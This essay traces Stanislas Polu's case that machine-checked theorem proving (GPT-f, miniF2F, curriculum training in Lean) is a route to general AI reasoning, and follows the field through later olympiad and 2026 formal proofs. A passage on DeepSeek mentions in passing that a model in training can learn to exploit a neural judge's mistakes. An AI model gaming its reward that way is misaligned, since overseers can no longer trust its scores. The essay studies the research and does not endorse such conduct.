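# Stanislas Polu's case for formal mathematics as a route to general AI reasoning

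## Polu's argument and the idea of machine-checked proof

Stanislas Polu is a software engineer who worked at the AI company OpenAI from 2019 to 2022, where he tried to get language models to prove theorems. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and Polu's were closely related to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. With Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, Polu argued that theorem proving in which a computer program checks every step is a good place to study and improve reasoning in general.

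Polu came to this work with no research training. He had studied at École Polytechnique and Stanford, worked at Oracle, and started a company that the payments firm Stripe bought, then spent almost five years at Stripe as an engineer. In Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, a 2024 podcast interview, he recalled being impressed by AI programs that played Atari games but wanting a project beyond games. He tried self-driving cars, then cybersecurity, then mathematics, which he ranked last of the three for direct impact on the world. Sutskever wanted to work with him anyway. OpenAI expected him to move to San Francisco, but he had just settled in Paris. After some negotiation, he joined the company's reasoning team as a contractor in September 2019. He left in September 2022, according to the profile site me.sh.

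### What a formal system does

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in the gaps, but a formal system allows none. It is a precise language for stating mathematics, with fixed rules for what follows from what, so a program can decide whether a proof is correct. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover called GPT-f (the f stands for "formal") for Metamath, a very simple formal system. A few hundred lines of code can check a Metamath proof, and the system's main library holds about 38,000 proofs.

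Metamath has only one kind of proof step, which Polu describes in *Introduction to OpenAI's Proof Assistant for Metamath*, a tutorial for newcomers. The user picks a theorem from the library and replaces its variables with specific terms so that its conclusion matches the statement to be proved (the goal). If the theorem has assumptions, each becomes a new goal, with the same replacements. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

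The GPT-f paper uses 3 + 2 = 5 as its example. Even this needs a proof in Metamath, which defines 4 as 3 + 1 and 5 as 4 + 1. A sensible first step is to apply the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. A program can match the theorem's conclusion to the goal and find that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5. But B does not appear in the conclusion, so matching cannot determine it, and the prover has to supply a term. Choosing 4 + 1 leaves two goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second follows immediately from the definition of 5. For the first, writing 2 as 1 + 1 and regrouping turns 3 + 2 into (3 + 1) + 1, which is 4 + 1 by the definition of 4.

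Polu (2020) announced the work in *GPT-f paper* on the forum of another formal system, Lean. The researcher Jason Rute explained this example to the other users there and pointed out that B could be anything. If B is 17, the step is still legal, but it leaves you trying to prove that 3 + 2 = 17. So a checker can reject illegal steps, but it cannot distinguish a useful step from a pointless one.

A prover therefore also needs proof search, which means trying many steps on many open goals until none is left. GPT-f keeps a tree of goals. It takes the open goal that the model reached with the most confidence, samples 32 candidate steps from the model, discards those that break the rules, and adds the new goals from the remaining steps to the tree. It repeats this up to 128 times in a standard attempt. In most formal systems the steps are tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler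 goals or close it. Some of Lean's tactics can finish a whole calculation in one line, whereas Metamath's only tactic is the substitution just described.

The 4 + 1 shows why Polu added a language model. Polu and Sutskever thought that a major limitation of automated provers, compared with humans, was that they could not come up with original mathematical terms. A language model readily produces such terms, though many are wrong or useless, and a checker rejects any wrong steps. In the Latent Space interview, Polu said the whole motivation was to try combining language models, which are creative but make mistakes, with formal systems, which can verify proofs but lack creativity.

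GPT-f writes out in full the theorem it tries to apply, instead of picking one by name, so it sometimes produces a theorem that is not in the library. Polu told Rute that the checker rejected these steps, along with those containing invalid substitutions. He added that his team was experimenting with a looser rule, under which the model could try to prove the missing theorem as an additional goal.

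### The argument, premise by premise

Polu and Sutskever gave three reasons for working on theorem proving and then compared it with the board game Go. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, returned to the comparison and explained what mathematics has that games lack. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Proving theorems very likely requires general and flexible reasoning. Polu and Sutskever call the domain "reasoning-complete".
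2. A program can check a proof quickly, so a prover can search through many candidates and know which ones succeed.
3. Checking also lets a system produce its own training data. That is valuable because good data for reasoning tasks is hard to collect.
4. Go has the same two conveniences, an automatic test of success and a way to generate data by playing, and AI mastered it. But games are narrow, and mathematics is not.

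The conclusion is that an advance in theorem proving is also an advance in reasoning more broadly.

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. Quick checking, self-generated data and the precedent of Go are reasons to expect progress at proving theorems, but not to expect that progress to carry over to a legal brief or a medical diagnosis. For that, theorem proving has to draw on the same abilities as other kinds of reasoning, and here Polu and Sutskever assert more than they show. Their label recalls "NP-complete", computer science's term for a problem into which every problem in a certain large class can be translated. Those translations have been mathematically proved. Polu and Sutskever offer nothing comparable for reasoning, and they hedge their own claim with "very likely".

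Even if proving theorems in general takes general reasoning, not every improvement in a prover is an improvement in general reasoning. A prover can close more goals because it has memorised more of the library or because it searched for longer. To tell which kind of improvement it is, you need to test the model on something other than theorems.

Go provides evidence both for and against Polu's argument. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, supports the method because it became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results, and Polu and Sutskever describe Go as a miniature formal system. Yet AlphaZero mastered a task that people thought took deep reasoning without becoming a general reasoner. Polu and colleagues concede that the reasoning learned from games is limited because games are narrow. They reply that formal mathematics is vast, so a strong result there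 would be "more meaningful" than one in a game and might even help with practical problems such as software verification, which means proving that a program does what it should. This is a reasonable argument that mathematics is more promising than Go, but it doesn't show that mastering mathematics would produce a general reasoner.

The premise about checking is the most secure of the four. In another 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dust’s Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, Polu still called formal mathematics a "very unique environment" for reasoning research. His reason was that in ordinary mathematics humans have to check a model's answers, at least to some extent, and this holds the research back.

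The premise about training data needs qualifying, because a checker guarantees that a machine-generated proof is correct but not that the model learns anything from it. GPT-f's training set included machine-generated exercises in arithmetic and algebra, and raising their share from about 1% to 5% made the models worse at proving library theorems. In the Metamath mailing list thread *GPT-f paper*, Polu (2020) attributed this to the exercises being too unlike the library. He thought it would work better to have a model conjecture statements that resembled real ones and then try to prove them.

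Polu had larger hopes for the proofs that a prover finds for itself. Commelin (2021), in *LeanStep (Jason + Jesse's talk)*, a discussion on the Lean forum, asked whether a GPT model could prove unaided that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof depends on thinking of the term n! + 1. None of the numbers from 2 to n divides it, so all its prime factors are larger than n, and there can be no largest prime. Coming up with this term is the 4 + 1 problem at a much higher level. Polu answered that success was highly unlikely with the data the model had seen. He hoped that a model trained on a growing stock of proofs found by search would "get a chance to build such intuitions". He also said that this would depend on the kind of statements the system worked on, which turned out to be a serious difficulty.

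### Two obstacles

By 2022 Polu and his co-authors had stated that formal mathematics differs from games in two ways, and that simply applying game-playing AI methods to it would probably fail.

One obstacle is that a prover has infinitely many possible moves. A Go player picks from at most 361 points, but a prover picks a tactic and often has to write a mathematical term to go with it, and there is no finite list of terms. It may need a witness, a specific object that proves something with a given property exists, or an intermediate lemma that appears nowhere in the statement. Polu had made the same point on the Lean forum in January 2021. He suggested that a Go program hardly needs a network to propose moves, because so few are legal, whereas in mathematics infinitely many steps remain even after the illegal ones are removed, so the proposals have to be good. The GPT-f approach already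 included a response to this problem, sampling the steps from a language model.

The other obstacle is that a prover has no opponent. When AlphaZero plays a copy of itself, its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the games get harder as it improves. A prover faces a fixed list of statements. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), a post by Polu, Jesse Michael Han and Sutskever, explains that if a statement is too hard, the prover has no obvious way to set itself an easier one first. When its search fails, it has no proof to train on.

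Polu and colleagues argue that the key role of self-play is to provide a curriculum, a supply of tasks of rising difficulty, and that this can be done by other means. Their remedy is to give the prover a large collection of statements of varying difficulty, without proofs. The prover proves the easy ones, trains on those proofs, and then attempts harder ones. Polu and colleagues conclude that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating suitable statements.

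This narrows the problem and also weakens premise 3. The system can make its own proofs, but somebody or something still has to supply statements worth proving, at the right level and in a formal language. The team wrote part of its collection by hand and hoped that automation would take over, for instance through autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language.

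### How much Polu claimed

Polu and Sutskever made their case cautiously. They wrote that theorem proving is an "appealing domain" for exploring reasoning, that it "might prove to be a fruitful domain", and that significant progress "may be possible". They wrote about neural networks and reasoning in general, but did not claim that formal proof is necessary for general AI or that a system good enough at it would amount to general AI. The 2022 post ends with a similarly cautious hope that its training method will help speed up "automated reasoning in general".

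Polu's less formal statements from those years are no bolder. On Twitter in September 2020 he announced that a language model with search was suitable for "formal reasoning and continuous self-improvement". In the GPT-f paper, continuous self-improvement means only that the prover keeps training on the proofs it finds. In the 2021 discussion with Commelin he stressed a nearer goal, a tool to help people who write formal proofs. Polu (2022) advertised a Harvard talk, *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, on the technical results of the paper of the same name. In his abstract for a Collège de France seminar, *On the mathematical reasoning capabilities of language models*, he promised to discuss the trade-offs between formal and informal proof and the limits of language models in both, which suggests he did not see formal proof as the only route.

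The connection to general AI came more from OpenAI, where he worked. The company steered its researchers by deciding who got computing power, and Polu told Latent Space that he generally got what he needed because solving mathematics fitted its direction so well. He was recalling this two years after leaving, and his account concerns OpenAI's priorities more than his own argument.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Gabriel Hubert, who later founded the company Dust with Polu, recalled a much stronger version of the thesis. He said Polu used to tell him that "maths is the door to software, software is the door to the rest". Hubert's example was critical software, which experts had proved correct by hand at great cost and which a machine might one day verify cheaply. The 2022 paper includes the step from mathematics to software as a possible application, but neither paper includes the step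 from software to everything else.

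## What the experiments of 2020–2022 showed

Polu's experiments tested two of his premises: that quick checking makes search productive, and that a prover can make its own training data. They provide much less evidence about whether theorem proving draws on general reasoning, because almost every score counts only formal proofs.

### GPT-f on the Metamath library

Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f on proof steps from the Metamath library, each paired with the goal it helped prove. They held back about 2,000 theorems, half for validation (the checks researchers make while developing a system) and half for a final test. To prove one of these, GPT-f could use only theorems that come earlier in the library.

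GPT-f's search always expands the open goal with the highest score, which is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the steps leading there. This penalises depth. If the model gives each of four steps a probability of 0.5, the goal they lead to scores about 0.06, so the search will first expand a goal reached by a single step with a probability of 0.1. The search therefore tends to spread out instead of following a promising line.

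The remedy was a value function, which estimates the probability that a goal is provable. To train GPT-f to make this estimate, Polu and Sutskever ran it on the training theorems, recorded every goal the searches reached, and labelled each one by whether the search had proved it. A step can leave several goals, and the proof needs all of them, so the value function multiplies their estimates. If a step leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, both get the value 0.45. The search therefore gives an easy goal lower priority when another goal from the same step looks unlikely to be provable.

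GPT-f proved 56.22% of the test theorems, against 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, the best earlier prover for Metamath. On the validation theorems, the improvement came in these stages:

| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| MetaGen-IL | 21.16% |
| GPT-f, 160 million parameters | 28.96% |
| GPT-f, 700 million parameters | 31.58% |
| The same, pre-trained on mathematical text and code | 42.56% |
| The same, after two rounds of retraining with a value function | 47.21% |
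| The same, with 32 attempts per theorem instead of 4, and longer searches | 56.50% |

The largest gain came from pre-training, which is training on other text before the model sees any formal proofs. With ordinary web text alone, the model with 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) proved 39.61% of theorems. Adding mathematics papers, a mathematics question site and program code raised this to 42.56%. Polu and Sutskever suggested that features useful for formal reasoning had carried over from this text. They conceded that many of these features might be shallow matters of syntax, but pointed out that the mixture did better than code alone. The difference was only one percentage point, which is thin evidence. The transfer was also from informal mathematics to formal proof, while Polu's argument needs formal mathematics to improve general reasoning.

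Making the model larger stopped helping at 700 million parameters. A model with 1.5 billion scored 42.39%. Polu and Sutskever suspected that the library was too small to train a model of that size, which made it more important to find out whether a model could generate its own training data.

Retraining the model on new proofs it had found for training theorems gave mixed results. Without a value function, two rounds of retraining improved the 700-million-parameter model only from 42.56% to 43.15%. With the value function, it reached 47.21%. The model therefore learned very little from its successful proofs alone, probably because it had already trained on human proofs of the same theorems. Most of the gain came from learning which goals it was likely to be able to prove, which it learned from its failed attempts as well as its successes. A smaller model, with 160 million parameters, did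 improve from found proofs alone, rising from 34.79% to 38.34%.

Even a small number of machine-generated exercises in GPT-f's training set helped. The larger model proved 76% of new additions after training on 100 machine-written proofs of nine-digit additions, compared with 12% without them. The full set of exercises also raised its score on library theorems by two points.

The results gave more support to the premise about checking. Doubling the number of attempts added between two and five points each time, from 2 attempts up to 32. The extra attempts helped because the checker could pick out any that worked, but they took a lot of computing. A standard evaluation took about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and each round of retraining needed about 20,000 GPU hours for the proof search on the training theorems alone. The comparison with MetaGen-IL therefore partly reflects scale,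 since that system had only about 300,000 parameters.

GPT-f also produced proofs that mathematicians wanted. In *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*, Polu (2020) told the Metamath mailing list in March that some of GPT-f's proofs were shorter than the library's, although it had been given only the statements. Alexander van der Vekens, who had written several of the originals, reported that one had shrunk from 33 essential steps to 16. In each of his examples, most of the saving came from a single library theorem that he had not used. The Metamath library eventually accepted 23 shortened proofs, which Polu and Sutskever believed were the first contributions by a deep learning system to a formal library.

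These were improvements to known results, and a member of the list found a still shorter proof of one theorem the next day. The same member suggested two harder theorems, and the prover failed on both. Polu explained that one proof was too long and that the other relied on a lemma the library hardly uses elsewhere. If the model did not recall the lemma's exact statement, it would in effect have to prove the lemma too.

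### miniF2F and the limits of a checked proof

Theorems from a library are an awkward test of reasoning because every formal system has its own library, and many entries are technical details of how that system represents mathematics. In *miniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) built a shared benchmark of 488 school, university and olympiad problems, which they translated into formal languages by hand at about 15 minutes each. Half of the problems are for validation and half for testing.

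The choice of formal system mattered a great deal. On its first attempt, GPT-f solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath, with a similar amount of training and the same search budget. A Metamath model of the same design had proved over 40% of held-out library theorems, so skill with the library carried over poorly to competition problems. Part of the difficulty was that even simple exercises can take hundreds of steps in Metamath.

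Lean has tactics that do such work automatically. One of the problems is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. Lean's tactic for nonlinear inequalities, nlinarith, cannot prove this unaided. GPT-f called the tactic and supplied some extra facts, including (a − b)² ≥ 0. The tactic could then do the algebra, since expanding that square gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab, so 2 ≥ 2ab and ab ≤ 1.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to measure what a formal system adds. They had taken 260 of their problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in ordinary English that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues presented in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). GPT-3, a much larger model than GPT-f, had solved 6.0% of the algebra problems in MATH and 3.9% of those in number theory (4.4% in the table by Hendrycks and colleagues). GPT-f solved 51.4% of the formal versions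 in algebra and 41.7% in number theory.

Zheng and colleagues called this comparison approximate, and it is weaker than it looks from the scores. GPT-f faced only 70 algebra and 60 number theory problems, spread across MATH's five difficulty levels, and the team had discarded problems where most of the difficulty was in the translation. GPT-f had also trained on mathematics and Lean proofs and could search for proofs, while GPT-3 had a few examples to imitate and had to write down an answer. Extra training alone probably does not explain the gap, because smaller models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on millions of mathematics exercises still averaged under 7%.

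The two models were also doing different tasks. A formal system needs a statement to prove, so when the original task was to find an answer, Zheng and colleagues usually wrote the answer into the statement. One problem from the American competition AIME gives four equations in a, b, x and y, and the task is to find the value of ax⁵ + by⁵. In the formal version, the task is to prove that the value is 20. Proving a given answer is sometimes almost as hard as solving the original problem, but sometimes most of the difficulty is in finding the answer.

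Comparing GPT-f with a simple prover that has no neural network gives a better measure of the language model's contribution. The simple prover, which works through a fixed list of Lean tactics, solved 31.4% of the algebra problems and 30.0% of the number theory problems. Those rates are more than halfway from GPT-3's to GPT-f's. At the highest difficulty level, GPT-f solved 5 of the 30 test problems and the simple prover solved 3. Much of the apparent advantage of formal mathematics therefore came from answers included in the problem statements and from automation that Lean's programmers had written.

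A more basic difficulty is that a checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means the same as the original problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the formal and original versions of every problem and found mismatches in more than half. Many formal versions were easier than the originals. For example, a 1997 olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers that satisfy an equation, but the formal version lists the three pairs. Another formal version adds three assumptions that the solver should have had to prove.

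Sixteen formal statements were impossible to prove. One has a counterexample because Lean's library defines the power 1/3 of a negative number differently from school mathematics. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected the benchmark, all five later provers they tested scored lower overall. They did not test Polu's prover, GPT-f, and they used a newer version of Lean, so GPT-f has no corrected score. Its score would probably drop too, since simplified problems far outnumbered impossible ones.

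Repairing a benchmark is hard. For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five benchmarks and their variants. Each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F still had eight faults that a program could prove were faults. The paper also describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success without a properly checked proof. At least three supposed proofs from a later prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, depended on that bug. Polu's premise about checking still holds, but it needs a qualification, because a checker makes proofs easy to verify but somebody still has to verify the statements.

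### Training on a curriculum of statements

The 2022 work took on the problem that a prover has no opponent to set it tasks of suitable difficulty. Polu and colleagues used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for proofs and training on them. Their version, for Lean, worked like this:

1. They pre-trained a model with 774 million parameters on web text and mathematics, then trained it on human proofs from mathlib, Lean's main library. This was the base model.
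2. The base model searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 mathlib theorems. The results provided training data for a value function.
3. The prover then searched for proofs of every statement in a chosen collection.
4. From the successful searches, the team kept the tactics that made up each proof and all the goals visited on the way, including those left unproved. They pooled this with the results of earlier rounds and removed duplicates.
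5. They went back to the base model, trained it on the pool along with the human proofs, and used the result for another round of searching.

The new value function estimated how long a goal's proof would be, whereas GPT-f's had estimated whether a proof existed. The new function steered the search towards short proofs and performed slightly better.

On mathlib alone, eight rounds of retraining raised the share of validation theorems proved at the first attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the prover had generated more than 90% of its training data. Polu and colleagues found that retraining worked better than repeated searches with a model that was never retrained, even after they adjusted for the computing power retraining used. This is much stronger evidence that self-generated data helps than the 2020 experiments had given. But each round updated both the proposals and the value function,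 so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new proofs themselves.

To test whether the prover could progress from easy problems to hard ones, the team wrote a program that generates inequalities. It starts from well-known results, such as the fact that a square is never negative, and combines them: for example, if p ≤ q and r ≤ s, then p + r ≤ q + s. The number of combinations sets the difficulty, from 0 to 6. The program produced 800 statements at each level, and the team supplied proofs only for 100 separate examples at level 1.

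At level 6 the retrained prover proved 6 of the 800 statements, while repeated sampling without retraining proved none. Six is a small number, and these inequalities are artificial, built from theorems already in the library. But the only proofs the prover had seen at that level were those it had found itself.

For miniF2F the team wrote another 327 statements by hand, mostly from two textbooks for competition students. The prover eventually solved 100 of them, and Polu and colleagues took this to mean that the collection had too few problems of intermediate difficulty. They trained on these together with mathlib and the inequalities. In the results, pass@k is the share of problems solved when the prover attempts each one k times:

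| miniF2F problems | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, before the eight rounds | 28.5% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Validation, after | 33.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| Test, before the eight rounds | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Test, after | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

OpenAI announced "a new state-of-the-art (41.2% vs 29.3%)". Both figures are the share of validation problems solved within eight attempts (pass@8). The test problems are a safer guide because researchers don't tune a system on them, and there the comparison was 34.5% against 29.2%. Even with 64 attempts per problem, the prover solved only 36.6% of the test problems.

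Some of the improvement also came before the first of the eight rounds, from newer training data, a larger search and the value function. The rounds added 3.4 points to the test score at pass@8, or about eight problems out of 244. Eight rounds on mathlib alone would have given 33.0%, so the specially made statements account for perhaps four of those eight problems. Still, the pass@8 score after the rounds was close to the pass@64 score before them, so retraining helped roughly as much as making eight times as many attempts.

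Adding the first value function, which had learned from mathlib, raised the pass@1 score on mathlib's validation theorems from 46.7% to 56.3%, but raised the miniF2F score only from 28.4% to 28.5%. More rounds of training on mathlib eventually improved the miniF2F score by a few points. Still, a large gain on one kind of formal theorem did not at first carry over to another, which counts against treating every advance in proving as an advance in reasoning.

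Some of the proofs were impressive. One problem requires showing that ((n + 2)! − (n + 1)!)/n! is a perfect square. The prover came up with n + 1 as the square root, then used tactics to confirm it. Polu had wanted language models to generate terms like this since the Metamath work. The prover also solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For one, it found a single line that gave the nlinarith tactic the right squares. Polu and colleagues acknowledge that the other was much weaker than the original, because the contest asked students to find conditions on two constants and the formal version supplied them.

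Another showpiece illustrates the translation problem perfectly. Both the paper and OpenAI's post offer it as an example of chaining several non-trivial steps. The original problem defines f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A and B differ, gives an equation linking f and g, and asks for A + B. The formal version mistakenly gives the second definition to f as well. Setting x = 0 then makes A equal to B, which contradicts the assumption that they differ, and from a contradiction anything follows. The prover's key move was to choose x = 0. Lean was right to accept the proof, but it proves nothing about the original problem. (This one came from the training collection, so it did not affect the benchmark score.)

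Polu and colleagues acknowledged that their prover could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, and that the intermediate lemmas it invented were often shallow. They described it as "still very far" from competing with the best students. A full run of the training loop took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on a single A100, then a leading AI chip. Larger models did better on a first attempt but needed so much more computing that a smaller model with extra attempts often did better for the same amount of computing. They wrote that proofs requiring many hard steps "remain beyond our current compute horizon".

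## Whether formal proof led to general reasoning

Other laboratories soon had the computing power that Polu's team lacked, and their systems reason far better than GPT-f, inside and outside mathematics. Whether this bears out Polu's argument depends on what feedback the systems learned from. Most of them used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The scores can come from three sources:

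- A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. Success with this signal supports Polu's premises about quick checking and self-made training data.
- A program checks only the result, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on a piece of software. This supports learning from automatic checks in general, but it doesn't require a formal system.
- A person or another model grades an ordinary written proof. If this works, what survives of Polu's case is the broad idea that mathematics is a good subject for research on reasoning.

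Researchers call a score from a proof checker, an answer key or a software test a verifiable reward, because a program can compute it.

### AlphaProof and the formal approach

Polu's approach had its clearest success at Google DeepMind. In July 2024 the company's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five human contestants solved.

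AlphaProof works much like Polu's Lean prover and also trains on the proofs it finds. The biggest change was in how it got statements to prove. Polu's team wrote its competition-style statements by hand, whereas Google DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a mistranslation that made a statement false could produce a useful training example.

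AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. When a problem was too hard, it generated variations of the problem and trained on the proofs it found until it solved the original. Polu's prover had no such way to generate easier problems.

Polu told Latent Space that the result was "mind blowing". He had spent three years working on the problem with the IMO as the goal, and a medal had seemed remote. But he saw "nothing too magical" in the method, which he described as reinforcement learning plus much more data from autoformalization. Google DeepMind had not yet published the details, so he based this partly on a recent talk.

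The result is good evidence for his premises about checking and self-generated data, with caveats. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind also credits separate "informal systems" with finding the final answers, which miniF2F's formal statements often included. AlphaProof only writes Lean proofs, so its success provides no evidence that such training improves reasoning about anything else.

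### Reasoning models without a proof checker

Two months later OpenAI released the first version of o1, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME competition with one attempt at each, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish details of the rewards.

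The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish its training method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a pre-trained model and rewarded it by fixed rules. A mathematics answer earned a reward if it matched the known answer, and a program earned one if it passed its tests. A minor rule required the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. This stage used no worked solutions, yet the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck its steps. DeepSeek then trained the final model, R1, on a wider mix that included worked examples and tasks that other models graded.

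DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Proof checkers appeal to researchers for the same reason. DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaZero but had little success, partly because there are far more ways to continue a text than there are moves in chess. Polu had described this obstacle in 2021, and his answer was to have a language model propose the steps and a formal system check each one. DeepSeek instead let its model write a whole solution and checked only the result. The training worked even though a solution with a faulty step could earn a full reward.

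This supports Polu's premise about automatic checking but suggests that formal proof wasn't specially needed. It doesn't show that his work led to reasoning models. The first of them came from OpenAI two years after he left, but the shared employer doesn't establish that his work influenced them, and AlphaZero had already learned from its own successes before he joined. Polu himself drew a different lesson, telling Latent Space that the excitement on OpenAI's reasoning team had been about scaling up computing power, and that AlphaProof and GPT-4 had shown this to be right. Since GPT-4 is a general language model, he was defending a belief in scale, with theorem proving as one application.

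### Gold medals with and without Lean

Both approaches were tried on the problems of the 2025 IMO. OpenAI announced that an experimental general-purpose model had solved five of the six, scoring 35 points, which is gold-medal level. The model worked under the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded them. Alexander Wei, who announced the result, said that proofs several pages long are hard to verify, and that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind also scored 35, with a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean.

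Systems working in Lean did about as well. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, solved five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution describes Aristotle as a large language model guided by a tree search like AlphaGo's, with a separate module that guesses useful lemmas. In December, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI*, the startup Axiom solved all 12 problems on the Putnam, a notoriously hard exam for American undergraduates, eight of them within the time limit. A DeepSeek system had the next closest AI result, with 103 points out of 120.

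So formal proof remained a strong way to do competition mathematics, but it was no longer the only one. A general model could reach the same level while keeping its other abilities, and its training was not limited to statements that a program could check.

### The computer-checked proofs of 2026

General models then learned to write formal proofs as well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that in September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance. People had expected this to take years. Claude is a general assistant, so in this case general language modelling led to skill in formal proof, the reverse of what Polu's premise needs. GPT-f's gains from pre-training were an earlier hint of this transfer.

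The same month, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI released the proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean. Lean seems to have checked the result rather than guided the search. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that formal verification then took another 17. Some agents may still have tested lemmas in Lean during the 88 hours.

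The Lean proof may not make the same argument as the written one. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI and science, summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the two do not correspond. If they are right, Lean's check establishes the theorem but not that the written proof is sound, and the 17 hours presumably included some new proving as well as translation.

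The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper came with it because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

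The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge and Claude had proved exactly that statement. This ruled out the kind of mismatch between formal and informal statements that had spoiled parts of miniF2F. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, independently written checker found no errors.

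Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the discovery at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The account is about mathematical ideas. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He adds that he and Claude "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the arguments came first. It is unclear whether Lean's checks of smaller lemmas kept Claude on course.

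Lean guides the search for proofs in some research mathematics. *AlphaProof Nexus advancing research math, solving 9 Erdős problems & more!*, a post by a project member, reports that a system built on formal proof search solved nine of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the most famous results came from general models, for which Lean was one skill among many. Those models may have trained against Lean's checker. If so, formal proof contributed something to their reasoning, but the proofs cannot show how much.

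### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Harmonic's founders share Polu's premise. Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math* reports that they expect mathematical ability to transfer to science, engineering and other fields, as it often does in people. The way to test this analogy is to train a model on mathematics alone and then evaluate it on other subjects.

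Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems, after the team had discarded the solutions with wrong answers. Each average below covers four tests:

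| Average score | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model's other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both models learned mathematics, but the one trained by imitation got much worse at tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The one trained by reinforcement learning got slightly better at following instructions and considerably better at answering conversational questions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas, but the ones trained by reinforcement learning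 transferred them more reliably.

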